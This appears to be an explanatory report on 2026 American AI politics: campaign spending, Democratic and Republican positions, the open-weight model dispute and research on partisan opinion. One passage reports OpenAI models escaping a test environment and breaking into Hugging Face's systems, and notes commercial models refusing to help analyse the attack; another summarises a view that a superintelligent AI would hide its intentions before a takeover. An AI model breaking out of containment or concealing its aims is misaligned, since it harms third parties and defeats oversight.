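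Even Trump's policy was less consistent than his language. The order he signed in June let the director of the National Security Agency use secret tests to decide which models counted as frontier models. By then, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let a federal centre review their models. On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

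### The split among Democrats

Democrats disagree about how far to go and whether to accept a weaker law to get one passed. Trahan chose to compromise, and wrote a draft with Obernolte, released in June, that would set national safety rules and block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that on the day the draft was released, a group of House Democrats led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The article also reports that the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft's limits on the states.

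Republicans were not united behind the draft either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted federal preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, not to Obernolte.

Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed in June that the government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies, arguing that they had built their models from the public's writing and art. The government would use its votes on company boards to block harmful decisions and could pay dividends to citizens. Trump told reporters the same week that he would discuss government stakes with the companies, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". Public ownership is a strongly left-wing policy, but a Republican president was considering a version of it while most Democrats had not endorsed it.

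Mathur gives several reasons for Democrats' caution. Some share the fear of falling behind China. Others want to protect consumers without seeming hostile to technology. Democrats also need campaign money, and AI companies and their investors had a lot to spend.

### Campaign money

Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, counting groups on both sides of the argument, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, the network that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million.

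Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the rival Public First network. Its allied committees include Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic has given the non-profit millions of dollars but barred it from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

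Public First's spending looks more Democratic when the Bores primary in New York is included. By October the group had put about $13 million into that race. In the other races with available figures, it had spent roughly $6.3 million on Democratic candidates, more than half of it to support Wiener's campaign for Congress, and $7.4 million for or against Republican ones. Donors who saw AI safety as a Democratic cause would be unlikely to have divided their money this way.

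Estimates of the money behind Bores differ. Gage counted $21.3 million on Bores's side, but Sledge gives that figure as the two networks' combined spending for and against him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so even a decisive loss for Bores would not have shown that voters opposed safety rules.

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then became cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become.

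### What the midterms showed

Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, more than the group spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, according to Stan.

A committee can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win, so claims about success rates can be misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI and cryptocurrency committees together spent $250 million, and most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing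 candidates.

Newsweek went further, concluding that members who favoured AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost as AI boosters. But most Republicans in Congress favour AI. If 70 percent do, as Mathur's figures suggest, a random group of 15 would include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight. It was also a bad year for Republicans generally.

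Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. Those advertisements were largely about electricity bills and tax breaks. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, a Republican, had sponsored a bill to protect consumers from the cost of upgrading the grid for data centres. The bill failed, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who accused him in advertisements of giving billions to the companies that built data centres.

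### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and several already have plans for AI. In June Lieu promised a framework from the House Democrats' group by the end of the year, and he has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Slotkin wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and is still calling for a pause and a ban.

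Two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, are founding a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, the Texas Republican. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. The caucus gives members of both parties a place to agree on a text, though it can't pass legislation. Amodei has published proposals for AI legislation and expects an intense few months for it. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky who is leaving the House, doubts that much will come of it. He thinks Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it" and that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them.

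Votes for an AI safety law will be hard to find even without the influence of donors. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the new Congress who have spoken of catastrophic risk from AI as serious. Amram used the AI model Claude for most of the grading and checked the senators more carefully than the House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill that all 42 senators supported would still need 18 more. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Any safety law that Trump opposes will therefore need many Republican votes.

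## Whether open-weight models have a political side

Open-weight models are hard to place on a left-right line. In the summer of 2026, 1789 Capital, the investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., signed a letter defending them alongside Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In 2023, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly criticised one of the first important open-weight models.

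Both sides accept the same technical facts. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the input and output filters that a company uses on a closed model. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a small fraction of what it cost to build. Publishing the weights also lets a university study the model, a start-up build a rival product on it, and a law firm use it without sending clients' documents to another company.

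An incident in July 2026 gave both supporters and critics of open-weight models evidence to cite. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's closed models escaped from their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But OpenAI could respond by pausing some of its training for two weeks and tightening its controls, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Nobody could have done the same for thousands of downloaded copies of an open model.

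### Arguments for openness

Lina Khan made the antitrust argument in July 2024, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. She told start-up founders that open-weight models could free small companies from depending on closed developers and the large cloud providers. Saunders's map of AI politics puts Khan among AI's opponents and Marc Andreessen among its supporters, yet the two largely agree on open weights.

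Andreessen's firm defends open models by appealing to the freedom to start a company. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which the firm published, says that cheap tools anyone can modify make it easier to enter a market. It cites an estimate that switching from closed models to open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. Buyers would gain that much only if the open models did the job well enough, and the firm invests in companies that would benefit from the switch.

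There is also a libertarian argument about ownership, which is that someone who uses a closed model depends on its maker and on the maker's government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. An open model running on a business's own computers would have kept working.

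Academics need models whose inner workings they can study. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi of Cornell University calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He adds that a variety of models may prevent everyone from relying on a single way of thinking. Artzi also works for Google DeepMind, though he says he wrote only as a professor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

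The argument from American leadership is that whoever supplies the models others build on will influence the technology everywhere. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They want the government to buy American open models and fund research on them. Someone could accept this case for promoting American models and also want restrictions on Chinese ones.

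### Arguments for limits

The argument from catastrophic misuse is that a few people with a dangerous model could do enormous damage. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that attackers could adapt open models to help with biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton compared publishing the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the American electronics chain. Artzi, who mostly favours openness, accepts part of this argument. He writes that determined people can get around a closed model's safeguards, but that keeping a model closed still makes a difference, just as locking a pistol in a cabinet is different from leaving it on the table.

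Concern about China leads to different limits. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, warned in a letter that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance. An American open-weight model would largely avoid this concern, because the objection is to who made the model.

Cotton's letter cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The claim from Andreessen's firm is much narrower, covering only developers who already use open-source tools. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, for example, and 80 percent of those chose Chinese ones, 20 percent of all start-ups would be using Chinese models.

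Liability is a third reason for limits. Artzi points out that when a company's model breaks into someone's systems, the victim has somebody to hold responsible, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI. If a stranger removes an open model's safeguards and attacks a hospital, the hospital may never find the attacker, and the developer can blame the person who altered the model. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). That would have given hosting companies a reason to be careful, but it would not have applied to someone running a model at home.

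### The record from 2023 to 2025

In February 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June, complaining that Meta seemed to have done little to assess how people might abuse the model. Later that year they proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Ramaswamy and Perault say the system would have let the government stop unlicensed releases and could have been especially harmful to open models.

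In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the results in July 2024. It looked at "marginal risk", meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If an attacker can already find instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The agency recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, while staying ready to act if the evidence changed.

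California's SB 1047 raised the question of what developers owe the public after releasing a model. Ramaswamy and Perault say the bill threatened open-source developers by making them monitor and control how others used their models. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, had amended it so that developers did not need to be able to shut down copies they did not control. But they still had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, which is harder when others can retrain the model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the question was not settled.

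In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could already download, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Officials judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI.

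The Biden and Trump administrations both decided against restricting open weights. Biden's officials thought the evidence of extra danger was too weak to justify restrictions, while Trump's wanted American models to spread. The Biden administration's reason depends on what models can do, so a judgement about 2024 models may not hold for 2026 models.

### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became much more intense after 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat the leading American ones in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40 percent less. Within days there were reports that parts of the Trump administration again wanted to restrict Chinese models.

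Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the response, an open letter published on 24 July (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). It argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine.

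The letter asks the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepts that companies may have legitimate complaints when rivals do this unlawfully. It does not mention China.

Reports give different numbers of signatories to the open-weights letter because companies kept joining. The first version had 25. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only if resellers don't count, since Microsoft's cloud business sells access to OpenAI's models. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) says the number reached 50 within about a day. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later but wrongly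 gave that as the launch-day total. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with an updated list, reports more than 270 as of 3 August.

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were all absent |
| About 25 July | 50 | OpenAI had joined, and Google signed the same weekend |
| 28 July | 77 | Amazon had signed on 27 July |
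| 3 August | More than 270 | Anthropic was still absent, the only leading American lab outside the list |

Early on 27 July, Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) listed Amazon among those that had not signed the letter. Later that day, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, announced that the company had signed. He said parts of the letter needed further definition but that Amazon supported its general direction.

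### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would not stop criminals or foreign armies.

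His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so whether it publishes weights doesn't affect this danger. His second fear is misuse and loss of control. He thinks open models may be riskier in this respect because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

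Amodei therefore asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether a model does what its makers intend.

He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to make and distribute. Openness could also help defenders more, so he wants tests to settle which is true. But it is much easier to test how much a model helps an attacker than how well hospitals and software companies would respond.

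The same test could also affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose a model gives useful help with 40 of 100 dangerous requests without filters, and its maker's filters reduce that to one. If the law allows five, the company can sell access to the model but cannot publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. Mandatory testing might therefore keep the most capable open models off the market even if no law mentions open weights. Amodei points to research on training methods that may make open models safer. If those methods fail, his rule and a ban would have similar results for the most powerful models.

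An American rule would also do little about weights published in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because biological weapons threaten it too. Until China agrees, mandatory testing would bind American developers, but people could still download Chinese models.

### Sacks and the White House

David Sacks, who still advised Trump after giving up the title of AI czar, used Kimi K3 to argue against regulation. Axios quotes him as warning that other countries "won't play by our rules" if America restricts itself with regulation. Before the letter appeared, he had also accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He has made a similar charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic since 2025.

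Sacks's argument goes beyond capture. Kahn reports that in August 2026, Sacks answered a post by Amodei by writing that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". On this view, it is a safety risk for one company or government alone to control the best AI, and competition protects against that risk. Amodei had argued in his post that open models only partly prevent such concentration, because training and running them still takes computing power. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their particular risks.

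Other officials were more willing to act against Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The same week, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well below other frontier models at cyberattacks, although it matched American models on coding benchmarks.

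The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* account of the administration's internal discussions. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they backed off and focused on making American models more competitive. According to the account, OpenAI and Anthropic had also pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's denial does not necessarily contradict this, because punishing a Chinese company for distillation would restrict a rival without banning open weights.

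In August the administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Congress was working on narrower limits. The Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using models, including modified versions, from ten named Chinese companies. A separate bill would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, which could lead companies that sell to the government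 to drop those models everywhere. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

### Party, business or belief

Party explains little about who stands where on open weights. Each of the main positions has supporters in both parties.

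| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Protect or promote open weights | Khan, Biden's Commerce Department | Sacks, Representative Gabe Evans |
| License powerful models, including open ones | Blumenthal | Hawley |
| Keep Chinese models out of the federal government | Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer | Representatives John Moolenaar and Nick LaLota |

Rep. Gabe Evans's bill to promote American open models passed a House subcommittee in September, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The proposed bans on Chinese models in government are bipartisan. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced one together in June 2025, MeriTalk reports, and Gottheimer and LaLota introduced another in October 2026. A politician could consistently support both Evans's bill and one of these bans,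 since the bill concerns American models and the bans concern Chinese ones.

Business interest explains companies' positions on open-weight models much better than political side does. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that need cheap models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both had been warning officials about powerful open models shortly before the letter. They also had a lot to lose. In the first half of 2026, the two companies received more than 60 percent of all venture capital committed to American start-ups, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

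The later signatures are harder to explain this way. Amazon has invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, but its cloud business also sells open models, so it had interests on both sides. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models and publish some open ones. Signing also required little of them, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release anything. Greenberg quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he wanted America to win "both in open source and proprietary models".

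Profit can also be too easy an explanation. A critic could say OpenAI signed to protect its reputation, and if it had refused, the critic could have said it was protecting its products. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is a better test, since the two have similar businesses and were both preparing to sell shares to the public. If business alone decided the matter, they should have acted alike, but OpenAI signed while Anthropic refused and accepted several days of bad publicity.

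Beliefs about danger help explain that difference. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the essays and letters of that July as competing theories of danger. Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Amodei had been warning about open models and biological weapons since 2023. Hinton, who left Google that year, gave a similar warning and had no product of his own to protect.

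Beliefs and interests are hard to separate completely. People who fear powerful AI may choose to work at Anthropic, people who sell chips may find it easy to believe that more AI makes everyone safer, and academics who defend openness get free models for their research. Business interest explains the first 25 signatures better than belief does, but the reverse is true of Anthropic's refusal.

### Harms that society can correct afterwards

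People who fear advanced AI do not necessarily oppose open weights. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the AI safety movement, wrote in August 2026 that most safety organisations had stayed neutral and that he was neutral too. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, separates harms that society can react to after they begin from harms for which the first warning would come too late.

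Alexander observes that governments dislike paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once one has begun. Safety advocates have limited influence, so he thinks they should use it on dangers where that reaction would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

He does not think open weights add much to that danger now, since nobody yet knows how to make even closed models reliably safe. If the leading labs learn how, their models should be about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would leave some time to prepare.

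Criminal hacking belongs in the other group. If people use open models to do billions of dollars in damage, Alexander expects the government to ban those models long before the internet collapses. He would rather let supporters of openness try to prove him wrong, partly because he thinks they have a point about freedom. Open weights are the only way for a person to own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

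Biological attacks are the hard case. Alexander notes that most such attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody. He expects AI to make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should come first and provoke a ban. He admits that a small attack might not come first, because attacks are rare and AI is improving fast.

How serious that gap is depends on how often people attempt AI-assisted biological attacks and how much time passes between the mildly helpful model and the extremely dangerous one. Nobody knows either of these. If people attempt two attacks a year on average, at random times, the chance of no attempt is about 2 percent (e⁻⁴) over two years and about 37 percent (e⁻¹) over six months. Some attempts would also fail without anyone noticing, which makes a useful warning less likely.

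A ban imposed after the harm also works less well for open weights than for most products. A regulator can remove a bad medicine from the shelves, but if someone uses an open model in an attack, a ban can only stop the next release, because people will keep their copies of the current one. Society can correct the damage only if it can defend itself against a model already in circulation. It often can defend against hacking, because companies can repair the faults that attackers use, but defences against a new virus take far longer. Someone who accepts Alexander's distinction could therefore choose not to restrict open models over hacking and still want every highly capable model tested for help with biological weapons before anyone publishes its weights.

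## Whether party loyalty will come to decide AI opinions

An issue is partisan when a person's party predicts their opinion of it well. Most AI policies are not yet partisan among American voters, although Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. Political scientists have two main accounts of how an issue becomes partisan. In one, party leaders take sides and their voters follow. In the other, voters keep their opinions and move to the party that shares them. Experiments show that people often follow their party on unfamiliar subjects, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies party cues (information about where a party or its leader stands) on AI policy.

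### Leaders first or voters first

Edward Carmines and James Stimson set out the leaders-first account in their 1989 book *Issue Evolution*, with race as the main example. In the early 1960s both parties had supporters and opponents of civil rights, and a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the act, to run against Lyndon Johnson, who had signed it. Politicians and activists in the two parties then moved apart on race, and their voters later did the same.

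In 1992, John Zaller explained how party loyalty could shape a voter's opinions. People come across a political message and then accept or reject it, often based on which side it comes from. When polled, they answer with whatever comes to mind. Well-informed voters in both parties move the same way when their leaders agree, but they are the first to move apart when the leaders disagree, because they know which message belongs to their side. In one of Zaller's examples, many Republican voters reversed their opinion of wage and price controls after President Nixon imposed them in 1971.

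Saunders, whose map of AI politics puts supporters and opponents of AI in both parties, has argued with the political scientist Alan Abramowitz for the other account since the 1990s. They accept that race started the change, but think voters did at least as much as leaders to cause it. As the parties' leaders became easier to tell apart, people with consistently liberal views moved to the Democrats and people with consistently conservative views moved to the Republicans.

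A single poll cannot show which process has taken place. Suppose 60 out of 100 Democrats and 60 out of 100 Republicans support compulsory testing of AI models.

| What happens | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Partisan gap | Everyone in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 60 | 0 points | 120 of 200 |
| 24 Republicans follow their leaders and drop their support | 60 | 36 | 24 points | 96 of 200 |
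| 12 Republican supporters and 12 Democratic opponents swap parties | 72 | 48 | 24 points | 120 of 200 |

The gap is the same in the last two rows, but testing loses majority support overall only when people change their minds. Researchers have to interview the same people several times to tell which of the two cases is happening.

The leaders-first account predicts that Republican voters will move towards Trump's view that the dangers of AI are a hoax and Democrats will move away from it, with people who follow politics closely moving first. If Trump changed his mind, many Republicans would change theirs. Saunders expects opinion to depend less on who currently runs AI policy. He expects people with settled views on technology, job losses and regulation to end up in the party whose leaders share those views.

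One weakness in Saunders's prediction is that AI is still a low priority for most voters. Few people will leave a party over AI alone unless it starts to affect them much more. The leaders-first account also has a weakness, because voters cannot follow a position they have not heard, and in September many Republicans were still unsure about Trump's handling of AI.

### Macy's ten worlds

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues tested whether a party could end up on one side of a new issue by accident. They recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two online experiments. They chose 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects and tested them beforehand to keep existing party differences small.

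In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to ten separate groups, which they called worlds. Nobody knew that other worlds existed. In eight of them, people saw which party had agreed more with a statement so far, in blue text for Democrats or red for Republicans. Each new answer updated this information for the next person in that world. In the other two worlds, people answered without this information.

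A party label can appear in such a world by chance. If the first ten people are five Democrats and five Republicans, and each answers by tossing a coin, the two parties will tie only about 25 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the eleventh person sees a label that is due only to luck. If that person leans towards their own party's apparent view, the label becomes a little more accurate, and the next person has slightly more reason to believe it.

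The first experiment was a survey of 2,271 people about possible future controversies. People agreed with their own party's majority 62 percent of the time when they had the information and 51 percent when they did not. The average gap between the parties rose from 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest.

These larger gaps were also less predictable. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that agreed more in one world agreed less in another. For example, Democrats favoured a statement about students' character in one world, while Republicans favoured it in four others. Across pairs of worlds, the parties swapped sides on an issue 49 percent of the time, about as often as would be expected by chance.

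Macy and colleagues then compared two predictors of the outcome, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone after them fairly well (0.67). Uninfluenced opinion, measured in the two worlds without party information, predicted it badly (0.18). Another passage in the paper gives 0.43 for uninfluenced opinion, which is still clearly lower than 0.67.

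Opinions on different issues became bundled in the same haphazard way. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to. On average, the links between issues in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in those links in another. This is some of the best evidence for Hyrum and Verlan Lewis's claim that alliances, more than principles, hold political bundles together.

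The second experiment, with 2,310 people, points to a more moderate conclusion. People competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would favour each statement. For each one, they chose an explanation for their party's position, then made the prediction, then gave their own opinion. Cascades still occurred, but now uninfluenced opinion predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42). The researchers think the task of explaining drew people's attention to the statement and away from what others had said. They conclude that outcomes become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal to each party.

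At least one of the 20 statements, about robot lawyers, concerned a use of AI. In one world Democrats backed it and Republicans opposed it. We can learn little from this about testing frontier models, and the experiments differ from real politics. Every question reminded people of their party, through its colours and by asking for an opinion "as a" Democrat or Republican. But nobody heard a speech, watched the news or argued with a friend, all of which can strengthen a party's influence. Online participants may also click without much thought, and their answers had no consequences.

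The early movers in the experiments were ordinary people who happened to answer first, while those in AI politics are presidents, senators and investors, who take positions partly because of their existing beliefs and their campaign donors. So the party divisions on AI are probably less random than those in Macy's worlds. Many people have also already formed opinions about AI, and majorities in both parties want more oversight.

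### How far voters follow Trump

Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which gave researchers an unusual chance to separate loyalty to a leader from loyalty to a set of ideas. Barber and Pope (2018) used his real statements for this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they surveyed 1,300 Americans on subjects including abortion, guns, climate change and the minimum wage. One random group answered without hearing about Trump. Another first read that he held the liberal position, such as supporting a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and a third first read that he held the conservative one.

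Many people moved towards whichever position they had read. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. The conservatives did so even when Trump's position was liberal. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does.

Barber and Pope's follow-up study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023), suggests that people follow a party leader somewhat less on issues they care about. They asked 978 people in 2018 how much they cared about each of 20 issues, and several weeks later showed them Trump's positions on a random selection. On a scale where opposing the liberal policy was −1, "don't know" was 0 and supporting it was 1, a liberal statement from Trump moved Republicans who did not care about the issue by 0.32 on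 average, and those who cared very much by 0.22.

A shift of 0.32 is equivalent to 16 of every 100 people going from opposing a policy to supporting it, and a shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11. So even Republicans who did not care about an issue mostly kept their opinion, although a shift of that size could still decide whether a policy has majority support. Caring about an issue had the opposite effect when Trump took the usual conservative position. Republicans who cared very much then moved further towards that position than those who didn't care. The estimates have wide margins of error, and Trump may have more influence over his voters than other leaders have over theirs.

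On this evidence, a Republican parent who is very worried about chatbots might resist a call from Trump to leave them unregulated. But one who sees AI rules as more government interference in business might readily accept it, because it fits what the party usually says. Which reaction is more common depends partly on whether Republicans come to see AI as a family issue or a business issue.

Party cues also weaken when a party's leaders disagree. Barber and Pope cite work by Alexander Agadjanian, who found in 2020 that conflicting information from within a party reduced the effect of its cues. Republicans hear many conflicting messages about AI. Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base* describes Republican officials, from state legislatures to Congress, warning that Trump's embrace of the AI boom could harm workers and children. But Trump may have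 more influence than they do. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised POLITICO/Public First poll about a tax bill, in which Trump's backing sometimes had more than twice the effect of endorsements from Republican lawmakers.

### Signs of party loyalty in views of AI

A proper test of whether party loyalty decides opinions on AI would describe the same policy to everyone and randomly vary whether they are told that Trump or the Democrats support it. Several recent studies come close. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) asked Democrats about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, after telling them that Trump and some Republicans were its main sponsors. All the questions shown to Democrats named the sponsors, so the answers cannot show what difference the names made.

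Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names from quotations about AI by well-known people and asked voters which quotations they found convincing. Showing the names to a second random group would have shown how much the speaker mattered. Their experiment with imaginary candidates varied the candidates' party, but it measured how people said they would vote, not whether they changed their minds about AI.

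*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registers an experiment in which 600 to 800 people answer questions about AI policies and divide $100 among four organisations. Beforehand, some reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and some on neither, with no mention of parties. If thinking about the economic group leads to different answers than thinking about the cultural group, the way politicians talk about AI could affect which voters the issue divides. The registration does not include results.

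Without a direct experiment, changes in opinion since Trump returned to office are the best evidence available. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey that repeated a 2024 question about AI companies. In both years, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But the share fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats, widening the gap between the parties from 1 point to 12.

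The Washington Times (2026) found a similar pattern in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' opinion had improved and Democrats' had become much worse.

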